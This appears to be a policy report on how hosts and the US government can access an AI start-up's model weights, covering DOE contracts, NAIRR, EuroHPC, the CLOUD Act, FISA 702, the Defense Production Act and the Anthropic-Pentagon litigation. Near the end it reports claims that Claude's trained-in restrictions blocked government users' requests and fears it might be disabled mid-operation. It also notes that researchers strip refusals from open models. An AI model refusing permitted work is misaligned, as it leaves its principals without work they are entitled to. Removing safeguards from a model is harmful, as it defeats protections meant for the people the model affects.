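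Whether the Department of Energy could offer a tenant both a subsidy and protection depends on whether the tenant wants to protect inventions or data. For inventions, the department says that no statute obliges it to take a licence under the proprietary contract, and it treats the matter as a policy decision. It has less freedom over data, because the statutes on spreading research results normally prevent it from keeping data produced at its laboratories secret. Its argument for an exception depends on the tenant having paid in full. That argument would not cover a subsidised tenant, so a facility that was both subsidised and confidential would probably need some other legal basis.

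One possibility is a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), which can protect data and which the Department of Energy already uses for commercial collaborations. But CRADAs are meant for joint research, so the host's scientists would take part in the work the start-up hoped to keep from them. The department says negotiating one can also cause significant delays.

Some of the reasoning behind the full-cost contract doesn't apply to AI either. The department justifies its modest claims partly on the grounds that, in its experience, companies come to test a material or confirm research they have already done in their own facilities, and rarely invent anything on site. An AI developer would create its main product on the host's machines. Officials who know this might decide that the state deserves a larger share.

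### What other schemes ask for

Other public schemes have different terms. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a US programme run as a pilot since 2024, gives researchers free use of machines, data and models from public bodies and companies. *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, a guide from Columbia University's IT department, says all results must be open and publishable because the programme has a strong public component. ACCESS, a related US programme, accepts applications from companies but also expects them to be ready to publish.

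NAIRR is also developing secure enclaves for projects that use sensitive data. These would protect the input data but would not by themselves entitle a firm to keep the trained model secret. In September 2026, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced that it was setting up a permanent operations centre to take over from the pilot, so the rules may change soon.

In the European Union, an AI start-up could receive free computing without the openness that NAIRR demands, though individual calls can add conditions. The EU's AI Factories are supercomputing centres with support staff, which the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU) develops with member states. LUMI, a supercomputer centre in the network, says that AI start-ups and other small AI firms can use the centres free of charge for innovation, while other companies may have to pay. In its answers to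 common questions, EuroHPC JU asks users to acknowledge the machine in their publications, contribute to events that publicise results and submit a final report, but it does not ask them to publish their models.

| | Department of Energy, free contract | Department of Energy, full-cost contract | NAIRR Pilot | EuroHPC AI Factories, industrial track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Organisations with an approved proposal, including foreign ones that may lawfully use the site | The same | US-based researchers and educators; start-ups and small businesses with federal grants | Companies established in the EU or an associated country |
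| Who owns the results | Tenant can keep patents; government gets a licence and unlimited rights in data | Tenant, with exceptions | Users must make results open, whoever owns them | The FAQ sets no rule |
| What users must report or publish | Inventions, a final report, and drafts of articles 14 days before publication | Inventions, a non-proprietary final report and an agreed list of results | Results, two progress updates and a final report | A final report; help with publicity events |
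| What the host may inspect | All code, files and data | All code, files and data | Depends on the site that runs the machine | The FAQ sets no rule |

The entry on who may use NAIRR comes from *NAIRR Program*, a page by ALCF, the computing centre at Argonne National Laboratory. Individual machines may also have their own eligibility rules, according to the same page. EuroHPC eligibility extends to countries associated with any of three EU programmes, according to slides from the ADR Association (2025), a European group for AI, data and robotics.

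The two blanks in the European column matter because a start-up can learn from the FAQ that it will not have to publish, but not whether the operator may open its files. For that, EuroHPC refers applicants to its access policy and the terms of each call. Some evidence suggests that start-ups want clearer guarantees. *Making Public Compute Work for Applied AI Startups* (2026), by the European think tank Interface, draws on interviews with five Polish AI companies in health care, space and defence. The companies welcomed free computing provided it came with protection for their data and intellectual property, and they wanted their part of the cluster isolated from other users. The paper also lists written sovereignty guarantees among the problems still to solve. The sample is tiny, and neither of Poland's two AI Factories was running yet, so the companies were describing what they would want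 rather than problems they had experienced. They did not say they feared the state in particular, and isolation from other users would not keep out the operator.

### What an application gives away

Public centres usually ask applicants to explain what they want the machines for, so a host can learn a firm's research direction before the firm uploads any files. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the firm itself gives the host the explanation.

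Dahan, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources*, describe what a NAIRR proposal must contain. To see how much it reveals, imagine a company of ten people with a federal grant, which makes software that finds cracks in bridges from drone footage. In private tests, a small model trained on the company's own footage did better than a much larger general model. The company now wants to train a bigger version. It asks for 40,000 GPU-hours (one accelerator working for one hour is one GPU-hour), made up of 20 trial runs of 500 hours each and a final run of 30,000. Its proposal, which must be under three pages, has four parts:

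1. The company explains its goal and method, gives a timetable and says how it will make the results public. A reader learns that the small model worked and when the company hopes to finish the big one.
2. It names the model it is starting from, the software and the data, and shows how its earlier tests led to the figure of 40,000 hours. A reader learns that it still has 20 variants to compare. If it plans to use 64 accelerators, the reader can also work out that the final run will take about 20 days.
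3. It lists any restrictions on its code or data. If a railway company owns some of the footage, this is where a reader finds out about the partnership.
4. It names all team members, with their job titles and roles in the project. A newly hired specialist in video compression would hint at what the company intends to do next.

At least two reviewers then read the proposal. A committee matches successful projects to machines. Every organisation that provides resources has a representative on the committee, and in January 2026 those organisations included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. A start-up could therefore be showing its plans to much larger competitors as well as to the government. Applicants can ask to stay hidden from the private partners, but only if they want government-funded resources alone.

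If the bridge company wins a place, the programme's public website will list the lead researcher's name and affiliation and the project's title and abstract, according to the NAIRR Pilot's *NAIRRPilot Call Instructions*. A rival can learn the subject and the approach from that entry, and can guess from the company's size that this is its main project. Under the pilot's current rules, the company also sends the programme short updates after one month and six months and a three-page report at the end, so the government can follow the project's progress without looking at the weights.

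Customers of a commercial cloud can normally order computing time without explaining the science behind their work. Public hosts ask for more information because they give away a scarce resource and must choose between applicants, and they tend to ask for more as requests get larger. For small NAIRR trial projects of up to three months, applicants fill in a form and may add a single page. In Europe, EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories* (2025) describes an entry-level scheme with a brief application and no competition, which can give a start-up access to a machine within two working days. Firms that need more than 50,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to running about 70 accelerators for a month, must go through a fuller evaluation. A developer training a large model from scratch could hardly avoid exceeding that threshold.

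A host that sells time at full cost could do without most of this, because it could allocate places by price. But NERSC requires approval of every project, even under its full-cost contract, and treats the decision as final. A firm that changed its plans partway through a project might have to explain why.

Selection also lets the state influence what firms work on. NAIRR's reviewers give priority to projects that match the programme's themes, which in January 2026 included scientific discovery, security and trust, and open-source models and tools. A start-up undecided about releasing its model might promise to do so to improve its chances. The themes also change. Argonne's page on the 2024 call lists farming, power grids and climate among the priorities, while the list that Dahan and colleagues presented two years later includes none of them. A firm that planned around one list might have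 a lower chance of being selected the next time it applies.

This steering is mild, because companies don't have to apply and can do unfashionable work elsewhere. It becomes stronger when a company cannot afford any other machines. A government that ran the only affordable SL5 facility could shape an entire field of small developers by choosing which to admit.

### Why hosts ask for so much

The most obvious reason public hosts set these terms is accountability for public money. Their reasons have little to do with wanting anyone's research. SLAC says the United States spent hundreds of millions of dollars on its two X-ray facilities, and the Department of Energy describes the government's licence and data rights as what it receives for its contribution. If a private firm could train a product on a public machine for free and keep everything to itself, taxpayers might fairly ask what they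 got for their money.

Hosts also have to prevent misuse. NERSC forbids using its machines to design nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and it could hardly enforce the ban without the right to look at what users run. When an intruder uses a stolen password, staff need to record the activity and share the record with other sites the intruder may have attacked. The Department of Energy's notice applies to both authorised and unauthorised users, so staff can presumably start monitoring someone before establishing who they are.

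The concern about money goes away when the tenant pays, so the department drops most of its claims to the tenant's inventions and data under the full-cost contract. Payment does not reduce the risk of misuse or intrusion, so the inspection clause is practically identical in both contracts, and a start-up that pays the full cost must still accept it.

These reasons would justify narrower powers than the hosts have taken. A host could catch misuse by inspecting a tenant's files only when it had a specific suspicion, with the tenant present and a record of what the inspectors opened. It could deal with intruders by sharing technical details of the attack without sharing the victim's files. Neither purpose requires a right to give a tenant's work to any agency, American or foreign, without having to give a reason. The department could rewrite the notice for a secure AI facility, but tenants would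 still want to know what they could do if officials ignored the new wording.

The inspection clause would be harder to narrow. Officials who host a powerful AI model may worry that it is dangerous, for instance that it could help someone design a weapon, and they would have to run it to find out. They would then ask for access to the weights on safety grounds, under a clause that NERSC's tenants already sign.

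## What can the United States obtain under the CLOUD Act, and does that include model weights?

Under the CLOUD Act, American investigators can obtain a customer's files from a cloud company. These files can very probably include model weights, although Congress wrote the underlying law with messages in mind.

### A server in Dublin

In December 2013 a magistrate judge in New York issued a warrant for a Microsoft customer's emails in a drug-trafficking investigation. Microsoft handed over the account details it kept in the United States but withheld the emails, which were in a data centre in Dublin. It argued that an American search warrant has no force in Ireland. Prosecutors replied that no search in Ireland was needed, because Microsoft's staff could retrieve the emails from the United States. They argued that Microsoft had to produce the emails, just as a bank must produce records from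 a foreign branch when a court orders it to.

The warrant rested on the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which governs when companies holding other people's communications must, may and must not disclose them. Congress had not stated whether the Act applied to data stored abroad. In 2016 a federal appeals court ruled for Microsoft, reasoning that the law protects users' privacy and that the intrusion would happen where the emails were stored. Other judges then disagreed in cases against Google, whose systems moved files between countries automatically. The Supreme Court heard the Microsoft case in February 2018. In March, before the Court ruled, Congress passed the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act. Prosecutors got a new warrant under that law, and the Court dismissed the case because there was no longer a dispute to resolve.

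The CLOUD Act's central provision, 18 U.S.C. § 2713, requires a provider to preserve, back up or disclose customer data within its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data are inside or outside the United States (*Required preservation and disclosure of communications and records*, official text on govinfo). *Defining the Scope of Possession Custody or Control* (2020), a law-journal article, explains that this test replaces location as the deciding factor.

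A provider possesses the files on its own disks and has custody of files it looks after for a customer. Control extends to data that somebody else holds but the provider can obtain. To decide whether a company controls data, some American courts in other kinds of cases have asked whether it has a legal right to the data, while others have asked whether it could get the data in practice. Under the second, looser test, an American parent company could well control files held by its European subsidiary.

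An American court can therefore order an American cloud provider to produce files stored in Europe, because the provider can still access them. Choosing the provider's Frankfurt region may give a start-up faster connections and some protection under European law, but it doesn't prevent such an order.

### How a demand works

Suppose a Danish start-up making speech-recognition models rents accelerators in Frankfurt from an American cloud company. US prosecutors suspect that one of the start-up's founders stole training code from a former employer in California.

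US authorities first need a provider the Act covers, which means either a service that lets people send communications or a "remote computing service", which stores or processes data for the public. The provider must also fall within the jurisdiction of American courts, but it doesn't have to be American. Microsoft's *The CLOUD Act*, an explainer for customers, says that "minimum" contacts with the US economy are enough, and that merely offering a service there over the internet may count. Microsoft benefits if European rivals look no safer than it does, and courts would examine each company's actual dealings, but the general point is right.

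Before any judge is involved, the prosecutors can tell the provider to keep what it has for 90 days, and they can extend that by another 90 (govinfo). If the start-up deleted its old checkpoints a week later, the provider might still have copies.

The legal process prosecutors need depends on the kind of data. They can use a subpoena, which needs no judge's advance approval, to get basic subscriber details such as names, payment methods, connection times and the types of service used. Other customer records require a court order, and to get one, prosecutors must offer specific facts showing that the records are relevant to a criminal investigation. For content they normally need a warrant, so a judge must find probable cause to believe that the files contain evidence of a crime. The 1986 text lets prosecutors get some stored content with less than a warrant if the government notifies the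 customer, but large providers have insisted on a warrant since an appeals court ruled in 2010 that the Constitution protects stored emails.

These rules do not let American agencies browse through foreign companies' data, contrary to another common belief about the CLOUD Act. Microsoft stresses that the Act permits no bulk access and that each request must identify specific accounts. In the Danish case, suspicion about one founder's code would not automatically justify taking every model the company had trained. A judge might still approve a wide search if prosecutors argued that the stolen method had shaped all of them.

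The start-up might not learn of this until later. Prosecutors using a warrant don't have to notify the customer, and a court can forbid the provider from telling the customer if it believes that doing so would endanger someone, lead to the destruction of evidence or seriously harm the investigation. According to its *Government Requests for Customer Data Report*, Microsoft tells customers before disclosing their data unless the law prohibits it, informs them once a secrecy order expires, and contests secrecy orders it considers unlawful.

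The provider can ask the court to cancel or narrow the demand by filing a motion to quash. The CLOUD Act created a special version of this motion for conflicts with foreign law. The provider must file it within 14 days and must reasonably believe both that the customer is neither American nor resident in the United States and that disclosure would risk breaking the law of a "qualifying foreign government". Such a government must have an executive agreement under the Act, and its law must give providers similar rights to object. So far only the United Kingdom and Australia have such agreements.

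Denmark therefore doesn't qualify. The provider could still rely on comity, an older doctrine under which courts show respect for other countries' laws, and argue, for example, that EU data-protection rules forbid the transfer. A judge would weigh the importance of the evidence, the interests of both countries, the penalties the provider faced and whether prosecutors could get the files another way. Microsoft's explainer is right that providers may raise foreign law, but for most European countries' laws they must do so under this vaguer doctrine, and a judge can order disclosure despite the conflict.

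Executive agreements mainly help foreign police. British investigators can now send orders for serious crimes directly to American providers instead of going through the US Justice Department and an American court. Microsoft received between 500 and 999 such orders for content in the first half of 2025. Neither country may use the agreement to target the other's residents. This restriction gives a British start-up little protection, because American prosecutors can serve an ordinary warrant on an American provider without relying on the agreement.

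If the challenge fails, the provider must hand over the data it has. Microsoft describes the Act as "encryption neutral", meaning it does not require providers to be able to decrypt their customers' data. If the Danish company alone held the keys to its checkpoints, the prosecutors would receive unreadable files and would have to seek the keys from the company itself.

### What Microsoft could not promise

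On 10 June 2025, a French Senate inquiry into public purchasing questioned Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, and Pierre Lagarde, its technical director for the public sector, both listed as witnesses in the Sénat's *Convocation* (2025). Heise's *Not sovereign* reports that the inquiry asked Carniaux whether he could guarantee that data Microsoft receives through UGAP, which buys for French schools and town halls, would never go to the American government. He answered, "No, I cannot guarantee it," in the translation given in PPC Land's *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access*. ActuIA's *Sensitive data and Cloud Act* quotes another statement from the hearing: "If we are compelled, we provide the data".

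Any lawful company would have to give the same answer about its own country's courts, though many people took Microsoft's answer as a confession. A French cloud provider, for example, can't promise to defy a French judge. The testimony shows that Microsoft is subject to American law, which was never in doubt, but it doesn't show how often American authorities use their powers.

Carniaux also said that Microsoft demands a precise justification for each request and tries to send the authorities to the customer instead. In May 2026 Corine de Bilbao, the president of Microsoft France, went further, testifying under oath to another parliamentary inquiry that Microsoft systematically contests requests for customers' data and had never given foreign authorities the data of a French public-sector customer (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 44*, 2026). Microsoft's own report describes a less combative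 routine, in which staff check every demand, reject invalid ones, try to redirect the police to the customer, and go to court when they see grounds for it.

Microsoft's figures give some idea of the results. They cover "enterprise" customers, which include anyone who rents computing from its cloud service, Azure, and so would include most AI start-ups on Azure.

| Half-year | Police requests for enterprise data, worldwide | Non-US customers whose content, stored abroad, went to US police | Of these, in the EU or EFTA |
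|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 166 | 1 | 0 |
| July–December 2024 | 173 | 5 | 0 |
| January–June 2025 | 168 | 5 | 1 |
| July–December 2025 | 190 | 3 | 1 |

Carniaux told the senators that, according to these reports, no European company had been affected in recent years. The 2024 figures support this. But Microsoft later disclosed that one EU customer, a contractor for the US government, was affected in the same half-year when he spoke.

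Microsoft rarely gives American police content belonging to foreign business customers, but the way it reports the figure makes it look even smaller. According to its explainer, these disclosures amount to 0.008% of all the demands it receives, but nearly all of those demands concern personal accounts such as Hotmail or Xbox. In the second half of 2025, Microsoft gave American police content from business customers in 31 cases. Three of those involved foreign customers with data stored abroad, which is a noticeable share.

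AI developers would normally store weights in Azure, not in an email account, so Azure disclosures matter most to them. Between July 2024 and December 2025, Microsoft reported only one disclosure to the police of Azure content belonging to a business, public or educational customer. An intruder, not the customer, had created that data, and the customer agreed to its release. Founders' personal accounts are a likelier target. In the second half of 2025, Microsoft received 115 American warrants for individuals' content stored outside the United States.

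These figures come from one company, and they leave out foreign customers whose data are in the United States. They also exclude national security orders, which Microsoft counts separately.

### Weights under a law from 1986

When Congress passed the Stored Communications Act in 1986, remote computing meant something like a firm sending its payroll to a data-processing bureau. The well-known rulings under the Act concern emails, messages and phone-location records. Any answer on whether a tenant's model weights count as content, which gets the strongest protection, therefore rests on the statute's wording, and a court could read that wording differently.

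The Act treats content as information about the substance or meaning of a communication, and an electronic communication can be almost any transfer of writing, images, sounds or data. Code and training data that a tenant uploads easily fit this description. Weights fit less well because they are created on the host's machines, not sent there by the tenant. But the provision on remote computing also covers material that computers create by processing what the customer has sent. A checkpoint reasonably fits that description because it results from running the tenant's code on the tenant's training data, so on this reading weights are content.

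A lawyer could dispute that reading by arguing that model weights are billions of numbers adjusted by a machine, so they are not a communication from anybody and carry no "meaning" in the statute's sense. The provision also covers only material derived from what the host received by electronic transmission. An SL5 facility has no outside connection, so a tenant might deliver its training data on physical disks, and the wording would then not cover the weights. The protection for stored material also applies only if the host keeps it solely to store or process it for the customer and has no authority to open it in order to provide other services. A host whose contract allowed it to screen data or test models for safety might not meet this condition.

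If weights were not content, they might count as "other information pertaining to a customer", which prosecutors can get with a court order and without showing probable cause. Or they might fall outside the Act, in which case an ordinary subpoena could be enough. A judge would probably hesitate to treat weights as customer records, because the Act lets providers give those records to private parties. Under that reading, the Act would not stop a cloud company from passing a tenant's weights to a competitor, although contracts and trade-secret law would.

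What counts as content may hardly matter for an American start-up. The Constitution's ban on unreasonable searches would probably protect its confidential files anyway, and careful prosecutors would get a warrant so that a court could not exclude the evidence later. A foreign company is in a weaker position, because the Supreme Court held in 1990 that this ban does not protect foreigners abroad who lack substantial ties to the United States. Such a company depends on the statute, so an adverse ruling on what counts as content would hurt it more.

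If the more natural reading is right, a private host's holdings would divide roughly as follows:

| What the host holds | Likely category | What prosecutors would need |
|---|---|---|
| Names, payment details, connection times | Basic subscriber records | Subpoena |
| Size and timing of jobs, power use | Other records | Court order |
| Applications and progress reports sent to the host | Probably records, or the host's own papers | Court order or subpoena |
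| Uploaded code and training data | Content | Warrant |
| Checkpoints and final weights | Probably content | Warrant |

The government can therefore learn a developer's research direction more easily than it can obtain the developer's weights. A month-long job on a thousand accelerators leaves the kind of record that prosecutors can obtain without probable cause, and encryption does not hide it.

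Prosecutors also need a reason to want the weights, such as a suspicion that a company copied a rival's model, exported one illegally or built one to commit fraud. A warrant would give them a copy as evidence, but the government would not own the weights. Examiners might still have to run the model to find out what it does.

### When the host is the government

All of this assumes that the provider and the state are different parties. The rules on compelled disclosure, reproduced in Combs Waterkotte's *Chapter 121*, concern a "governmental entity" that requires a provider to hand something over, which a government has no need to do if it runs the machines and already has the files.

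The host may not be a covered provider. *18 U.S.C. § 2713*, an annotated copy of the provision, defines a remote computing service as one provided "to the public", and a secure facility that admits only approved tenants might not meet that definition. In 1998 a federal court ruled that a company did not serve the public by letting an outside consulting firm use its email system. A tenant could argue that a national laboratory open to any qualified applicant does serve the public, and the text doesn't settle the question.

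A tenant would probably be worse off with a host that the CLOUD Act doesn't cover. The Stored Communications Act bars providers that serve the public from volunteering customers' content to anyone, or customers' records to the government, except in listed circumstances such as emergencies. A host that falls outside the definition of a provider faces no such ban, so its staff could pass a checkpoint to another agency without breaking this law.

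Even a host covered by the Act could disclose a user's data, because the Act allows disclosure with the user's consent, and users of the Oak Ridge supercomputers consent when they log in. The notice they accept also warns them to expect no privacy, which would weaken any claim that a warrantless search was unconstitutional.

Private contractors run most of the Department of Energy's laboratories, and a court might treat one of them as a provider on whom the government has to serve an order. But the department is the contractor's client and owns the site, so the contractor would be reluctant to challenge the order in court.

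If a European government ran a facility with its own staff, American prosecutors would have no obvious company to serve with a legal order. They would probably have to ask that government for help under a treaty. The CLOUD Act would become relevant if the government hired an American cloud company to operate the machines.

### Section 702 and the intelligence agencies

A foreign AI developer has more reason to worry about section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) than about the CLOUD Act, the law that worried Carniaux's questioners. Police use the CLOUD Act to investigate crimes, but intelligence agencies can use section 702 to learn about foreigners who aren't suspected of any crime.

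Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence each year submit their procedures for choosing targets and handling data to a secret court, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. If the court approves, the government can direct communications companies to help it collect the communications of non-Americans it reasonably believes are abroad. No judge reviews the individual targets, who numbered 349,823 in 2025 by official estimate, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), an article on a community news site.

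Microsoft reported that orders for content under FISA as a whole affected between 33,500 and 33,999 of its accounts in the first half of 2025. The law permits it to publish only such ranges, which don't separate personal accounts from business ones. They also overstate the number of people, since one person can have several accounts. Still, they suggest that the five foreign business customers of the same half-year are a small part of the government's access to data.

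Nobody outside the government can say whether the agencies have collected model weights this way, because the orders are secret. The law's definition of foreign intelligence includes information about a foreign power or territory that relates to American national security, and an official could plausibly argue that this covers a leading foreign AI model. Microsoft points to a presidential directive that forbids using section 702 to give American businesses a commercial advantage. The directive would not stop an agency from collecting a model for its own work, which is the more likely motive.

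In April 2024 Congress widened the range of companies that must help with surveillance. The surveillance court and its appeals court had refused to force an unnamed company to cooperate because it did not fit the statutory definition of a communications provider. *The New York Times* reported that the dispute was about data centres. Congress then added to the definition any other service provider with access to equipment that transmits or stores communications, with exceptions for places such as hotels and restaurants. The Justice Department promised to use the new wording only against the kind of provider in the court case. A company that rents out racks and machines but runs no communications service can now expect to be covered, so a tenant can no longer avoid the law by renting bare metal or rack space instead of a full cloud service.

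Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but collection has continued. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing orders and directives stay in force until they expire. The court approved the latest set on 17 March 2026, so the authority runs until March 2027, according to the Brennan Center, an advocacy group. Senator Mark Warner said that companies would withhold data once the law no longer protected them from lawsuits (The Washington Times, 2026). But the Congressional Research Service notes that this protection also continues for existing directives, and that the court can hold a company in contempt for refusing. Yahoo refused during an earlier lapse in 2008, and the court ordered it to comply.

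*Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a plan by supporters in Congress to revive the law by attaching it to the annual defence bill. As of 18 November, Congress had not settled the matter. Much of the debate is about whether officials should need a warrant to search the collected data for Americans' communications, a requirement that would not help a Danish start-up. Such a company would benefit considerably if Congress let the authority expire, because the government would then generally have to persuade the court that each target was probably a foreign power or its agent, and few commercial developers are either.

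American agencies could still spy abroad under Executive Order 12333, a presidential order that governs intelligence work. Microsoft is right that the order contains no power to compel companies, so an agency relying on it has to take the data itself or find someone willing to hand them over. The Sénat is therefore wrong to list the order among the American instruments that can force a provider to disclose data.

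### A company that can refuse

Microsoft held off one warrant for more than four years, until Congress changed the law. In the second half of 2025, just over half of the police requests for its enterprise customers' data yielded no data, because Microsoft rejected them, had no data, sent the police to the customer, or the requests were withdrawn. A private host can lose, as Yahoo did, but it makes the state give reasons to a judge and later publishes how many requests it received.

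In a state facility, an official who wanted a tenant's weights might only have to ask a colleague. There might be no warrant to contest, and no transparency report would record the access. Microsoft's low numbers therefore can't tell us how often a state host would look, because they come from a system in which looking is slow, partly public and may end in court. They do suggest that American police, when they have to justify themselves, have shown little interest in what business customers store on rented machines, though the intelligence agencies' interest is unknown.

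A start-up that moves from an American cloud to an American state facility remains under the legal power of the same government. It becomes more exposed because it loses a host with its own reasons to resist government demands. Microsoft loses business from foreign cloud customers if they think it gives in easily, while a government laboratory depends on the state for its budget.

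## Which other powers can force a developer to hand over or change a model?

A search warrant gives American investigators a copy of existing files. It does not entitle the government to use a seized model for its own work or oblige the developer to change anything. A few other laws might both let the government use a model and force the developer to change it. A government that hosts a developer or buys from it can also apply pressure without a legal order.

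### The Defense Production Act

The broadest American statute is the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed during the Korean War so that the president could direct private industry for national defence. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, separates its powers. (Rozenshtein, a law professor, later filed a brief supporting Anthropic in court.)

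A priority order puts the government ahead of other customers for something a company already sells. Agencies routinely use these orders, including for software.

The president can also make a company accept a contract under the Act, and can allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions the president thinks necessary. The government used the allocation power to ration copper and aluminium in the 1950s but has rarely used it since, so its limits are unclear.

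A separate part of the Act lets the president demand reports and records and inspect premises and property. The Biden administration used this power to make AI developers report on their training runs, safety tests and protection of model weights, under an executive order that the government has since rescinded.

An official who wants a model could demand the weights, demand that the developer drop its terms of use, or demand that it retrain the model to behave differently. The chances of success vary with the power and the demand:

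| Power | Hand over the weights | Drop the terms of use | Retrain the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority order | Weak, unless the firm already supplies copies | Arguable | Weak |
| Compelled contract or allocation | Arguable but untested | The government's best case | Doubtful |
| Information gathering | Covers facts about the weights; a copy would be a stretch | Does not apply | Does not apply |

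The outcome depends mostly on whether the government is asking for an existing product or a new one. By default, a company may reject a priority order for something it does not supply. A start-up that sells only online access to its model could say that it has never sold a copy of the weights. Anthropic would find that harder to argue, because it already provides models that run on Pentagon systems it cannot access.

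Officials could instead try to use the Act's power to allocate materials. The Act defines materials to include products and the technical information that goes with them, and model weights might fit either description. But forcing a company to permanently give up its main asset goes much further than rationing copper. Rozenshtein notes that courts are sceptical when the executive claims vast powers based on vague wording, and that the Supreme Court recently struck down the core of President Trump's emergency tariffs on that basis.

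The information power threatens a developer's research direction more than its weights, because it is meant for collecting information such as reports on planned training runs. If a company asks for confidential treatment, the government cannot publish the company's submissions unless the president finds that withholding them would harm national defence. This keeps the reports from competitors, but other agencies may still see them.

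The government would argue that the model is the same product whatever terms of use the contract sets, while the developer would reply that a model without restrictions is a different product, which it doesn't sell to anyone. The regulations let a company reject a buyer who won't accept its usual terms, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Rozenshtein thinks neither argument is certain to win, but that the broad allocation wording favours the government.

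Retraining a model looks much more like making a new product. The government could reply that the Act's definition of services includes developing critical technology. The nearest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, which a magistrate judge in New York refused to order, but the FBI was relying on a weaker statute. A developer could also argue that forced retraining violates freedom of speech because it makes the developer build a model that expresses values the developer rejects. The Supreme Court has not settled whether training a model is a form of expression.

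A government that obtained the weights would have little need for the other two demands, because it could run the model for any purpose and, with some chips and competent engineers, retrain it. Researchers have repeatedly removed trained-in refusals from openly published models with fairly little extra training. A start-up mainly worried about how the state might use its model therefore has at least as much reason to worry about copies of the weights as one worried about competitors.

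Hosting matters because the government could address an order to whoever runs the machines. The Act protects anyone who complies from being sued for damages over it, so a cloud company that handed over a customer's files under an order would have a defence against a claim for breach of contract, and less reason to resist. The customer could argue that the order was unlawful, but possibly only after the company had handed over the files.

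These powers were due to expire on 30 September 2026, but Congress extended them to 11 December in a stopgap spending bill, whose text appears in the Congressional Record on govinfo. The bill became law on 2 September, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026). A House committee has also worked on a longer renewal, *To modernize and reauthorize the Defense Production Act of 1950* (U.S. Congress, 2026). In early December the Defense Production Act therefore had days left, but Congress has extended it many times before, so a long lapse seems unlikely.

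### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The government has threatened to use the Act's strongest powers against the AI developer Anthropic, in a dispute that began over a contract and concerned what the Pentagon could do with models it already had. Officials did not issue an order under the Act. The government did not try to seize a model, although people sometimes cite the case as proof that it did.

The fullest account is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its commercial ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare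 and mass surveillance of Americans.

Anthropic's terms bound the Pentagon only by contract. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked the models or alter them once they were in place, and it had no technical means of enforcing the terms. The Pentagon still fought strikingly hard to remove the terms, presumably because its lawyers expected somebody to hold the department to what it had signed.

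In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run autonomous weapons and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, offered to help the department move to another supplier if it preferred one.

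On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei and set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners. Alternatively, the department might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply its models without the restrictions. The second threat implied that the department needed a supplier that the first treated as too dangerous to buy from.

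Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month transition for departments that depended on it. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

That last instruction would have affected Anthropic's computing as well as its sales. The large American cloud companies are military contractors, so Hegseth's announcement, read literally, barred them from renting Anthropic the machines it uses to train and run its models.

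#### Two designations and two courts

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two statutes. The first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, lets the defence secretary exclude suppliers from national security systems because of the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert those systems. The second, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, covers the risk that "any person" may do so or "otherwise manipulate" the technology. It also lets the department act before hearing from the company in urgent cases. Anthropic challenged the first designation in California but had to challenge the second in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

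Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, set out the government's case in a four-page memo, writing that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He complained that the company wanted a say in operational decisions, had questioned the use of its technology during an active operation, and had become hostile in the press. Two days later Michael sent Amodei revised contract language and wrote that they were "very close here".

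In March the California court temporarily blocked the government's measures. Its *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* records Anthropic's position that the government could have its technology only if it agreed to rule out the two uses. But on 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the second designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed one company's financial losses against the risk of courts managing the military's AI supply during a war. MeriTalk reported that the combined effect was that Anthropic lost its Pentagon contracts but could work with other agencies, and defence contractors could use Claude for anything except their Pentagon work.

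On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims in California. Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a hearing before imposing the penalty. She also found that the designation failed under the statute, because Anthropic was not the kind of saboteur Congress meant it to cover, and that section 3252 did not authorise Hegseth to order every defence contractor to stop dealing with a supplier.

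By then, little of the evidence of danger remained. The government no longer relied on the claim that Anthropic had hidden access to deployed models, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose inner workings are opaque. Lin also pointed out that officials had kept negotiating after the designation and were still discussing joint work on Anthropic's newer Mythos model, which was hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage.

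The government won the other case on 25 September. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for a two-judge majority that the Pentagon had ample grounds for the exclusion. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and these had stopped it from carrying out government users' requests more than once. The argument over a military operation abroad had also left the department unsure whether the model would perform when needed.

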